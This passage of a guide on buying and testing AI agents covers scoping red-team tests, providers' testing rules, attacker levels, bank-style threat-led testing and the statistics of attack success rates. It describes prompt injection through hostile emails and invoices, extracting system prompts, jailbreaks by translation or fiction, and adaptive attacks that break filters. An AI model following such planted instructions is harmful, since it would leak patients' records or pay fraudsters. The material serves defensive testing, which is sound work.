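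All of these parties can do their own work properly and still leave the hospital exposed. The developer attacks the model using its own sample tools. The vendor tests the application with invented emails and a dozen documents that every user may read. The integrator confirms that a search for a patient returns the right files, and the hospital checks its clerks' accounts. Every test passes. But because the vendor's manual specified "read access to documents", the integrator supplied an account that can open every patient's file. The integrator expected the vendor's software to limit each search, while the vendor expected the account to do so. As a result, the assistant can search the whole archive, and nobody has tested how it responds to a hostile email with that access.

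Official guidance can encourage this division. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which explains how to apply the AI Controls Matrix, tells each provider to focus independent assessments on the components, processes and data it is responsible for. This is reasonable for an audit, since a vendor can't take responsibility for a model it doesn't own. The guide also tells application vendors to focus on integration security and on checking inputs and outputs, so a vendor that follows it should examine some of the connections between components. But the vendor can't test the hospital's connections until the integrator has made them.

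The hospital therefore has to make one party responsible for an end-to-end test after the integrator finishes. This will usually be the hospital itself or an assessor it hires, because only the hospital deals with both the vendor and the integrator.

The end-to-end test should include any platform the vendor built on. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed prompt injection flaws involving Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, two products for building agents. Outsiders could use the flaws to steal an organisation's data, according to *The AI and Copilot Risks Your Organization Needs to Understand*, a page by the security consultancy HALOCK. A customer couldn't have repaired either platform, but one who found the leak could have reduced what the agent could read.

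### What the large providers let customers test

The hospital may need permission from companies it has never dealt with. Permission to test rented servers and one's own software is fairly easy to get. In 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring approval for penetration tests on its Azure cloud. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lists services that customers can test without asking. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers don't need to give notice if the test affects only their own projects.

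Some providers do not let customers test certain services. *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, for example, prohibits all customer penetration tests of AWS's call-centre service. A hospital whose assistant sent messages through that service would have to ask AWS for evidence of its security.

In its rules of engagement for security testing, however, Microsoft encourages customers to try to break the safeguards of AI systems, including restrictions in the standing instructions, as long as they stay within their own accounts and systems. Testers must report a flaw in Microsoft's services immediately and may not exploit it beyond a first proof of concept. If one step in the attack on the council's assistant had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft service, the testers would have needed Microsoft's consent to go on to the next.

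OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. It doesn't explain whether a test counts as solicited when a vendor or a hospital asks for it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without its prior authorisation. The policy also applies to people who use Anthropic's models through a cloud company or another firm's product, which would include the hospital's testers. It allows security testing that a system's owner has authorised, so the vendor could argue that a hostile email tests its own product and not Anthropic's. A written answer from Anthropic would be safer than relying on that argument.

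Google prohibits customers from probing its cloud services for vulnerabilities unless their agreement expressly permits it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans bypassing safety filters, although Google may make exceptions, for example for scientific reasons. AWS bans intentionally bypassing safety filters in its AI services.

One test can fall under two sets of rules. On Bedrock, through which AWS rents out models, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of the model developer's policy as well as its own. The hospital should therefore send both companies a short description of the test, with dates and account names, and ask for written consent. (What the vendor's contract must add is a matter for a later section.)

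The account the testers use also matters. For models that it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, runs automated investigations, and may suspend customers for severe or repeated abuse. A good adversarial test looks a lot like abuse, so if the testers share an account with the live assistant, the referrals office could lose its assistant. A separate account avoids this, provided that the hospital tells the provider about it, since Anthropic forbids opening extra accounts to avoid detection.

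### Four common exclusions

**Production data.** Vendors have good reason not to want testers near real patients' records. A successful attack could send a real diagnosis to a stranger, and the test may leave copies of the records in other companies' logs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes keeping inputs and outputs for up to 30 days for some models. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers to process protected health information unless they have signed a healthcare addendum.

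The test is usually run on a copy with invented people, as in the council's pilot. The hospital's copy needs the same permissions as the real archive and the same awkward features, such as bad scans, duplicate names and old files. Otherwise it will resemble the vendor's dozen sample documents. Someone should then compare the copy's settings with the live system's, because an account that can open 200 files in the copy may be able to open two million in the live system.

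**Third-party models.** The vendor doesn't own a third-party model and may have no right to authorise an attack on it. The hospital can accept a test that excludes the model's training and internal workings, but the test must still cover how the product behaves with the model running inside it. A careless phrase such as "excluding third-party AI services" takes both out of scope.

The hospital can also ask for the developer's own evidence. In OpenAI's *Security Measures*, for example, OpenAI commits to penetration tests of its services at least once a year. Its May 2025 agreement also lets business customers request its latest audit reports annually. However, those reports are confidential, and the vendor may share them only with its affiliates, employees, contractors and agents. The hospital is none of these, so it would need OpenAI's consent to read them. (OpenAI has issued a newer agreement,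 dated January 2026, and the vendor should check the terms that apply to it.)

If the developer refuses permission for attacks, the testers can assume that an attacker already controls the model. They bypass the model and send the search and message tools the requests that a hijacked model would send. This will show whether the rest of the system limits the damage, but not how easily a stranger could hijack the model.

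**Social engineering**, or tricking people, can humiliate staff and disrupt a ward. Microsoft also bans using its services for phishing. The hospital could brief a few volunteers, give them a mixture of honest and manipulated drafts, and count how many bad ones they approve. This matters when the vendor's main safeguard is a clerk who reads every draft. Volunteers who know about the test will probably be more alert than a tired clerk, so they are likely to miss fewer bad drafts than the clerk would. The exclusion of social engineering should cover only the deception of people. Otherwise, a vendor might argue that it also covers deceptive emails to the assistant, which would exclude the hospital's most important entry point.

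**Denial of service** means making a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic. Cloud companies forbid this because other customers share their servers, but they may allow a planned load test. For Connect Customer, AWS requires customers to get approval at least two weeks ahead and to test between 6pm and 6am. The testers can also look for a single email that makes the assistant search over and over, which takes hardly any traffic. They can try this in the copy with a spending limit, since Schellman warns that unmonitored use of a rented model can run up a large bill.

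### The hospital's scope statement

The hospital can now write its scope on one or two pages and attach it to the testers' contract.

| Item | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Find out whether an outsider can obtain a patient's document or details, make the assistant send false medical or appointment information, or make an urgent referral look routine. Report any other serious vulnerability. |
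| Components | The model as the product uses it, including any fallback model; the vendor's instructions and filters; the search and message tools and their accounts; staff screens; connections to the inbox and records; logs and alerts. |
| Entry points | Email text, subject lines, sender names, attachments, file names, scanned letters, documents that patients upload, clerks' questions. |
| User roles | Outsider with an email address, patient with a portal account, referrals clerk, nurse, vendor's support engineer. |
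| Data | 2,000 invented patients, with documents as messy as the real ones. Twenty files contain unique phrases, so that the testers can recognise a leak. |
| Exclusions and reasons | Real patient records, for privacy. The model's training and internals, which belong to the developer. Deception of staff who have not volunteered, for their welfare. Flooding, because other customers share the servers. |
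| Test environment | A copy in a separate cloud account, with the versions, filters and permissions planned for launch. Outgoing messages reach only mailboxes that the testers control. The vendor changes nothing during the test without telling them. |
| Rules of engagement | Named testers and dates. Written consent from the hospital, vendor, cloud company and developer. Testers may plant text, create false referrals and trigger every tool. They stop and phone the hospital if a real record appears, and report serious findings the same day. |

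The user roles don't specify how much each attacker knows or how much help the testers get. The next section discusses both. If the budget is too small to test everything in the statement, the hospital should drop an objective instead of a component. Leaving out attachments would make the results for all three objectives doubtful, while a test that covers only the theft of documents, but follows every route to it, would still give a clear result for that objective.

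A compliance-style scope for the same purchase might read: "The assessor will carry out an annual penetration test of the vendor's customer portal and internet-facing servers, using a recognised web testing method and one standard user account. The test excludes third-party services, social engineering and denial of service. The assessor will also review policies on access, logging and AI risk."

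Nothing in this is improper, and the testers might find a stolen-password problem that needs an urgent fix. But they would start from the portal instead of the inbox, where the hospital's attacker starts. Excluding third-party services removes the model from the test, and possibly the mail system and the records connection too. With their standard account, the testers would confirm that a clerk can't open another department's files, but would not learn that the search tool can. They could finish on time and do everything they promised without testing any of the hospital's three objectives.

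### When the tools shrink the scope

Even with a good scope statement, the testers may cover less than the hospital expects, because their software can't test everything in it. CSET compares this to testing a bank vault. Testers who carry lockpicks and rope will examine the building's defences, while testers who have the personnel files will try to talk an employee into opening the vault. Carrying lockpicks might even spoil the second test by making employees suspicious.

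CSET examined 23 resources for AI red teaming and related evaluation, of which 18 could run tests directly on a system. Some are like benchmarks, with ready-made attacks and fixed assumptions about the attacker. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, focuses on prompt injection. These tools are quick to use, but their fixed lists of attacks may miss those that develop over several messages. Others are harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, which provide the software for running tests while the team supplies the attacks and some of the code. A harness can fit the hospital's threat model much better, but only if the testers can program.

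More than half of the 23 tools used an AI model to judge whether an attack had worked. CSET found no tool with a built-in process for human scoring, and no documentation that discussed how reliable the AI scores were. CSET found the tools through contacts among red teamers, so the proportions may not hold for the whole market. CSET's view that AI systems lack the creativity for good red teaming also looks dated, given how well Gray Swan's automated attacker did in 2026.

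The hospital's testers could easily choose a tool that sends prompts to a chat window and scores the replies. That tool can't put an instruction in a scanned letter or check an outside mailbox, so it would miss a theft that leaves no sign in the reply. Before the test starts, the hospital should ask the testers how they will deliver an attack through each entry point and where they will check whether it worked.

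## How strong an attacker should the testers imitate?

Testers should imitate the strongest attacker the buyer needs to withstand. That choice determines how deep the test should go. A buyer who doesn't choose will probably get whatever depth fits the budget, and won't know which attackers a clean report applies to.

Suppose a furniture retailer is buying an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders, and pays any bill under €5,000 without human approval. A bored teenager, an invoice-fraud gang and a foreign intelligence service can all email it a false invoice. They differ in how long they will keep trying, how much they can find out, and what else they can do, such as bribing an accountant.

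### RAND's five levels of attacker

In a 2024 report on protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), RAND defined five levels of attacker, which it calls operational capacities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. Each level describes the maximum resources one operation could draw on.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
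|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited security skills | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
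| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest powers | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and help from a state |

OC3 covers attackers as different as a famous criminal group and a single disgruntled employee. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. For the retailer, OC3 includes both the fraud gang and an accountant who knows that nobody reviews bills under €5,000, so testers who imitate only the gang would miss attacks by insiders.

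OC4 attackers include hackers, spies and people who can break into buildings. A state can give them legal cover and intercept communications for them. The leading countries can run more than 100 such operations a year, so a company doesn't have to be a national priority to become a target. A firm that supplies parts to an army might well be a target. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

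RAND's definitions take precedence over the titles. They describe capability, and the number of people in them is only a comparison, so a lone criminal whose AI tools do the work of ten experienced professionals belongs in OC3.

The budgets can also mislead. RAND points out that a state pays much less for an attack when it can reuse tools it already has. Similarly, the retailer's bank account alone may not justify months of a criminal's work, but an attack that works on all 500 customers of the same product could.

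Weak attackers can also do serious harm. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated some methods as feasible even for OC1, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. These methods succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. Testers who imitate OC3 should therefore try these easy attacks first.

RAND also matches tests to its levels. To withstand OC2, a system needs a penetration test by an accredited outside organisation. For OC3, RAND adds continuous penetration testing and an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design, code and employees' credentials. The team can also ask for any access that would let it test other parts of the system. For OC4, the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

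The 31 experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about the defences needed at the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about those needed at the top. Some thought the OC3 defences would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

Buyers can borrow RAND's descriptions of attackers, but not its estimates of what each level of attacker can do, because those estimates concern the theft of model weights and leave out prompt injection unless it leads to code execution. There appears to be no similar set of estimates for attacks on an office agent.

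### A red team to match the attacker

Gekker and colleagues propose detailed specifications for red teams, matched to attackers from OC3 to OC5. The leaders they consulted ranked this proposal second among all the proposals for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues list what a specification should cover but don't set a team size or number of days for each level. The last column of the table below shows how the retailer might fill in the list for OC3. Its entries are illustrative, except for the two deadlines for fixes.

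| Item | What Gekker and colleagues want specified | The retailer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Depth of expertise, in both conventional security and AI | Two specialists in payment systems, one in attacks on language models |
| Size and duration | Person-years of elite expertise, plus an operating budget | Three people for four weeks |
| Starting access | How much internal code and access the team gets | The vendor's instructions and code, and a junior accountant's login |
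| Permitted methods | Malicious code, social engineering, real or simulated spying, physical entry | False invoices, and phone calls to staff who have volunteered |
| Duty to fix | Deadlines by severity, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, then a retest | The same deadlines, with no live payments until the retest |

Gekker and colleagues want this much detail because vague guidance lets an organisation underfund its testers, restrict them heavily and still claim to comply. They also recognise that some organisations will reject rules that are too rigid.

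They want specifications to cover cases where the testers notice a weakness but run out of time to exploit it, and cases where a finding calls for a new design instead of a patch. If the retailer's agent takes bank details from the invoice itself, for example, the vendor could keep adding filters for suspicious invoices, but it would do better to make the agent pay only into accounts already on file.

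According to Gekker and colleagues, buyers can generally find commercial red teams that imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. They write that "no commercial service can fully simulate" OC5, and this includes Irregular, the firm where three of them work. They think government-run teams, which can draw on secret intelligence, could do better.

A test would come closer to imitating an OC5 attacker if the testers started with what such an attacker might already have obtained: an insider's credentials, entry to the building, full knowledge of the system, and the network access that a previously unknown software flaw would provide. The test would then show what the attacker could do from that point, but not how hard it would be to reach it. If a vendor advertises "nation-state" red teaming, the buyer should ask which level the testers imitated and what they were given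 at the start.

Gekker and colleagues are mainly thinking of AI laboratories, whose model weights a state might want to steal. A furniture retailer can reasonably decide not to defend against OC5.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

In a black-box test, the testers start with only what an outsider would have. In a grey-box test, they also get some inside information or access. In a white-box test, they get the design, the code and almost anything else they ask for. With an AI product, there are several extra things to give the testers.

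| What testers receive | What it saves | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) | Days of coaxing them out of the model | Secrets in the instructions, or rules that nothing except the model enforces |
| Tool definitions, which list each action the agent can take and the inputs it accepts | Guessing what the agent can do | An action nobody meant to expose, such as changing a supplier's bank account |
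| A copy with the filters turned off | Rewording each attack to get past the filter | What happens after an attacker does get past |
| Logs | Guessing why an attack failed | Attacks that nearly worked, and whether anybody would have noticed |
| The model's weights | Queries to the live service | Attacks calculated from the model's internals |

Testers who have the model's weights can calculate how each change in an invoice's wording affects the model's response and search for a wording that makes the attack succeed. Most vendors can't provide the weights because they rent the model from another company. If the model's weights are public, attackers can download it and practise on it, so the testers should too.

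Results with the filters off need a separate heading in the report, because nobody will run the product that way. They are still useful for checking whether the product has a second layer of defence. RAND's OC3 benchmark calls for two independent layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers try each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of either one as a failure of the system's security. If the retailer's agent pays any invoice that gets past the filter, the product has only one layer.

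Inside information can save much of the time in a short test. Suppose the retailer's testers have ten days. They might need four of them to discover that the agent accepts new bank details when a supplier's record is blank. If they had the tool definitions and the code, they could find this on the first morning and use the rest of the four days to look for less obvious flaws.

Vendors often object that a real attacker wouldn't have the access and information that testers are given. This is partly right. If testers needed the source code and a staff login to get a false invoice paid, the retailer is in less danger than if they needed only an email address. But some attackers, such as the retailer's accountant or one of the vendor's former engineers, do have inside knowledge. Others can buy the product and study it, or extract the standing instructions from the model, as the experiments in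 NIST's catalogue did.

When testers imitate outsiders, giving them inside information mostly makes up for their shorter time. The European Central Bank's guide to testing banks, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains that real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law, while testers have a deadline and must behave ethically. Knowledge of an internal network is often the hardest thing to get by legitimate means. Reading an internal document on their first day gives testers information that an attacker might work out in six months.

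The buyer can answer the rest of the objection by asking the testers to record what help they needed for each finding and whether an attacker could have managed without it. A black-box exercise is still a good way to learn whether staff notice an attack. But if testers working without help find nothing in ten days, they may only have run out of time.

### How banks test against real adversaries

Financial regulators already run tests matched to particular attackers. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires some firms to undergo such tests. It has applied since 17 January 2025 and takes precedence over TIBER-EU, according to the ECB's guide for the banks it supervises (ECB, 2025).

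In a TIBER-EU test, the bank first chooses its critical functions, such as payments. For each system that supports them, it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the testers such as gaining the ability to alter a payment. The regulator's staff follow the test throughout.

An outside intelligence firm then studies which groups attack banks of this kind and how they work. It also looks for what those groups could learn about this bank, including leaked passwords, vulnerable software and careless posts by employees. The bank selects at least three attack scenarios from the firm's findings. The scenarios in the firm's report must together cover stolen information, corrupted data and interrupted services. One scenario may use methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet. This option would suit tests of AI agents, since few criminal groups have a long record of attacking them.

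The red team runs the scenarios on the bank's live systems. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack. The ECB contrasts this with ordinary penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up". For example, after weeks of failed phishing emails, the testers might receive an employee's login and continue from there. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed DORA rules, allows leg-ups only when the testers can't advance alone, whether for lack of time or another reason, and have no other reasonable option. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over the flag or disable security controls. Turning off an AI product's filters would conflict with that advice, so it belongs in a separate laboratory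 exercise.

Nobody passes or fails. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders replay the attack together and discuss what each side did.

These tests are slow. The ECB allows up to six months for preparation, then suggests four to six weeks for intelligence and two or three weeks for the test plan. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. That adds up to ten or eleven months if preparation takes the full six months. *The Big TIBER Encyclopedia* (2024), by NVISO, a firm that runs such tests, reports that the closing work then took from two weeks to more than six months. Because of the cost and effort, banks normally repeat the test only every three years.

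Published costs are scarce. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a guide to the DORA rules, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 and a typical length of 9 to 14 months. These figures are only a rough indication, because the company gives no source for them and doesn't have to undergo the tests itself. The Commission requires a red team of at least a manager and two testers. If all three worked full time for 12 weeks, they would spend 180 person-days, although the rules don't require full-time work.

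The European Commission requires such a complex and risky test only of firms for which it considers the test justified. These include systemically important banks, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt one of these firms if its risks don't warrant the test.

The retailer doesn't need anything on this scale, but it can use the same method cheaply. Its testers could spend a day reading about recent invoice fraud, write three scenarios and agree on a flag for each. It should test more often than every three years, since its vendor may change the model several times a year. Unlike a bank, it should run the test on a copy of the system.

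### How much to trust the assessor's conclusion

A buyer can't tell from the strength of the imitated attacker whether the assessor saw the real product. A vendor might give a first-rate red team a specially hardened version, or withhold documents that would have helped the team find a flaw.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The levels express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

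Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline. It matches the best current practice, but auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and covers more of the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

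Brundage and colleagues cite penetration testing as a precedent for deep access. Companies already show sensitive information to penetration testers, financial auditors and potential buyers under carefully controlled terms. An AI developer could let a few auditors read certain documents on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The retailer could propose the same arrangement to its vendor, with the testers reading the standing instructions in the vendor's office and taking no copies.

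The proposal is also stricter than the banking rules about how long findings stay valid. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true, which may happen within days or weeks. For the retailer, a finding might assume a certain model version and a €5,000 limit, and it would lapse if somebody raised the limit to €20,000.

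Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from wider auditing. The retailer won't commission such an audit, but it can ask whether the company that built the vendor's model has had one, and at what level.

### Four tiers for buyers

A buyer can choose a tier by considering the worst thing an attacker could make the product do and who would gain enough from it to try.

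| Tier and example | Attacker | Evidence | Testers' access | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting tool with no private data and no power to send anything | OC1 | Certificate, results on known attacks, summary of an outside penetration test | Ordinary user account | 0–2 |
| 2. Assistant that searches internal documents but can't send or change anything | OC2 | Full report of an outside test, plus a short test of the buyer's own setup | Grey-box: standing instructions, tool definitions, logs | 5–15 |
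| 3. Agent that makes small payments, or reads patient data and sends messages | OC3, including an insider | Deep test of the product, end-to-end test of the buyer's setup, retests | White-box except for a rented model's weights; a staff login; filters on, then off | 40–80 |
| 4. Agent that can move a bank's money or change treatment at many hospitals | OC4 | Threat-led test with intelligence about likely attackers | As in tier 3, plus planned leg-ups | Up to 180, over at least 12 weeks |

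The attacker levels come from RAND, and the 12 weeks come from the European rules for banks. The figure of 180 tester-days is based on the smallest permitted team working full time. The other tester-day figures and the matching of products to attackers are illustrative. No published standard appears to set tester-days for AI products.

The retailer's agent belongs in tier 3, as does the hospital's referral assistant from the previous section. The drafting tool needs very little testing while it only drafts text, but the buyer has to choose the tier again if the vendor adds a "send" button or a connection to the staff's files.

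Changing the product is sometimes cheaper than testing it more deeply. If the retailer lets the agent prepare payments but requires an accountant to release them, an attacker who manipulates the agent still has to fool the accountant. If the payment system also refuses any account that isn't on file, a false invoice can at worst send money to a genuine supplier. The retailer might then reasonably choose tier 2, provided the testers confirm that the agent can't bypass either limit.

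The same reasoning applies above tier 4. A buyer who expects OC5 attackers can't buy a test that fully imitates them, so the buyer should assume they will take over the agent and should limit what it can reach.

### The vendor's case against deep tests for everyone

Suppose the retailer's vendor has 300 customers in tier 3, and each asks for a 60-day test every year. The tests would take 18,000 tester-days a year, which the customers would eventually pay for through higher prices. Most of the testers would examine the same code and report the same flaws. The vendor's engineers would spend their time answering testers' questions instead of fixing the flaws.

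Deep tests for every customer could also make the product less secure. Three hundred teams would hold the vendor's standing instructions, and many would hold working attacks that could leak. With so many tests running, the vendor's security staff might dismiss a real attack as another test. A small vendor might stop selling to customers who ask for a test.

These are good arguments against 300 separate deep tests, but the customers could share one. If the vendor and its customers commission a single 80-day test of the common product, and each customer adds five days on its own setup, the total falls to 1,580 tester-days. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

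The banking rules already provide for something similar, a pooled test, in which several financial firms that use the same technology supplier are tested together. One designated firm supplies the documents, monitors the test and assesses the common risks, while each of the others still makes its own risk assessment. The ECB adds that at least one scenario should cover the supplier's systems.

For the invoice agent, a few customers could choose the objectives and the attacker level, and every customer could read the report. The most demanding customers should have a large influence on these choices, because a test against OC2 would be little use to customers in tier 3. If the vendor chooses alone, it may prefer an easy test.

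A shared test can't show what the agent does with the retailer's own supplier records, payment limits and staff accounts, so the vendor still has to allow each customer its few days of local testing. When the vendor changes the model, the shared result goes out of date for all 300 customers.

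## How many attempts are needed before a clean result means something?

If about 300 varied attempts all fail, a buyer can be reasonably confident that the attack success rate is no higher than 1%. That may be enough if a successful attack would only be a nuisance, but not if it would be a disaster, because an attacker who has a 1% chance on each attempt and can keep trying is likely to succeed before long.

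### How small chances add up

Suppose each false invoice has a 1% chance of tricking the furniture retailer's agent into paying a fraudster. The agent withstands one invoice with probability 0.99, two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and 100 with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A fraudster who sends 100 invoices therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

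1 − (1 − p)^k

With 400 invoices, the fraudster's chance rises to 98%.

The formula doesn't work with a success rate averaged over easy and hard attacks. If every task in CAISI's hijacking experiment had been equally hard, the average success rate of 57% per attempt would have made success within 25 attempts almost certain. The measured rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, presumably because attacks on some tasks hardly ever succeeded.

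A single refusal is weak evidence for the same reason. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and now old model. The model refused all 50 when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%.

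### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the retailer's testers make n attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A clean result sets an upper bound on the attack success rate, and a product with a rate above that bound would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), testers need 299 clean attempts to get the bound below 1%.

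| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column shows the worst case, and the true rate may be much lower. But if an attacker can make as many attempts as the testers did, the chance of a break-in could still be as high as 95% after a clean result. To get that worst case down to 5%, the testers need to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker.

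Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Kaur compares a product that fails 0.1% of the time with one that fails 0.05% of the time. In a test of 520 prompts, the worse product would get a clean result 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly helps buyers tell which product they have.

Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence. In an invented example of Kaur's, a campaign breaks 90% of weak products but only 10% of strong ones. If the campaign fails to break a product, the odds that the product is strong rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same for the two products above. A campaign that breaks 90% of both weak and strong products would not help the buyer tell which kind they have.

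### Repeats and near-copies

Suppose the 300 false invoices consist of ten tricks, each sent 30 times. The repeats are useful because the model varies its answers, and 30 clean attempts put an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate of each trick. But if a filter recognises a trick's wording, it will block all 30 copies. The testers have tried only ten tricks, so up to 26% of similar tricks might still work.

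Changing the date or the supplier's name in each copy of an attack makes little difference. Repeating an attack with the model's randomness turned off tells you almost nothing new, since the model will tend to give the same answer each time. A report should therefore give the number of different attacks and the number of repeats separately.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled, such as tricks from a public list. It does not cover a fraudster who adapts each invoice after a failure. One defence that Nasr and colleagues broke let through 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Running the fixed attacks another 10,000 times would only have made the 2% estimate more precise.

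### What the percentage is a share of

Suppose testers pursue ten goals against the hospital's referral assistant and make 50 attempts at each. Fifteen of the 500 attempts succeed, twelve on one goal and three spread across two others. The attack success rate is 3% if the testers count attempts and 30% if they count goals. If they group the goals into three scenarios and the successes fall in two of them, the rate by scenario is 67%.

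The success rate per attempt shows how hard an attacker has to work, and the success rate per goal shows how much the attacker can eventually achieve. The rate per goal depends on how many attempts testers allow for each goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study whose own attack scored 89%, compared with 31% for a rival attack. The study's attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the rival had one. With 392 answers, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed 98% of the time.

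Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the attempt limits. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat one that hides it in layers of fiction by 64% to 32% on one model. With the new limits, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole change.

The model's settings matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. A vendor who tests each attack once could miss this increase.

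### Why a single run misleads

Testers should run a test many times under the same conditions, as Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi argue in *AVISE* (2026). They demonstrated AVISE, an open-source tool for automated security tests, with 25 scripted conversations in which the attacker pretends to want to prevent a crime. In one, the attacker poses as a teacher worried that students are making fake passports. A second language model reworded the attacker's later messages to fit the target's replies.

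AVISE recorded between 2 and 21 successes in 25 conversations with each of nine models, or 8% to 84%. These rates are very rough. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 2% to 25% for 2 successes in 25, and from 4% to 30% for 3. AVISE counted two successes against Qwen 3.5 and three against Nemotron 3 Super, but when Lempinen and colleagues read the conversations themselves, they found three real successes against Qwen and two against Nemotron.

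AVISE's own reports recommend at least 100 runs, but Lempinen and colleagues ran the 25 conversations only once per model with the rewording and once without. They therefore didn't measure how much results vary between identical runs.

### When the judge is wrong

An automated judge's mistakes can be larger than the differences testers want to measure. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when a simple judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one model, most of the answers they checked were only the request translated back into English.

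The judge in the AVISE demonstration was also a language model. In the 225 conversations with reworded messages, it counted 113 successes and the human reviewers counted 108. In the conversations without rewording, it counted 60 and they counted 19, a success rate of about 27% instead of 8%. Lempinen and colleagues explain that these conversations often departed from the script, and that they had designed the judge for conversations that followed it.

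Testers can correct for such errors if people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula published in 1978. In terms of attacks, it is:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successes. Suppose the retailer's judge flags 120 of 1,000 attempts, and the human check finds a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The corrected success rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. This is consistent with the judge's count, since 82 real successes would produce about 74 correct flags and the 918 failures about 46 false ones, or 120 in total.

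The corrected figure is still an estimate. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the human check. The judge's error rates in one test also can't safely be used to correct the results of another. In the AVISE conversations with rewording, the judge's detection rate was 94% and its false alarm rate was 10%. Correcting the 27% with those rates gives 20%, still more than twice the true rate.

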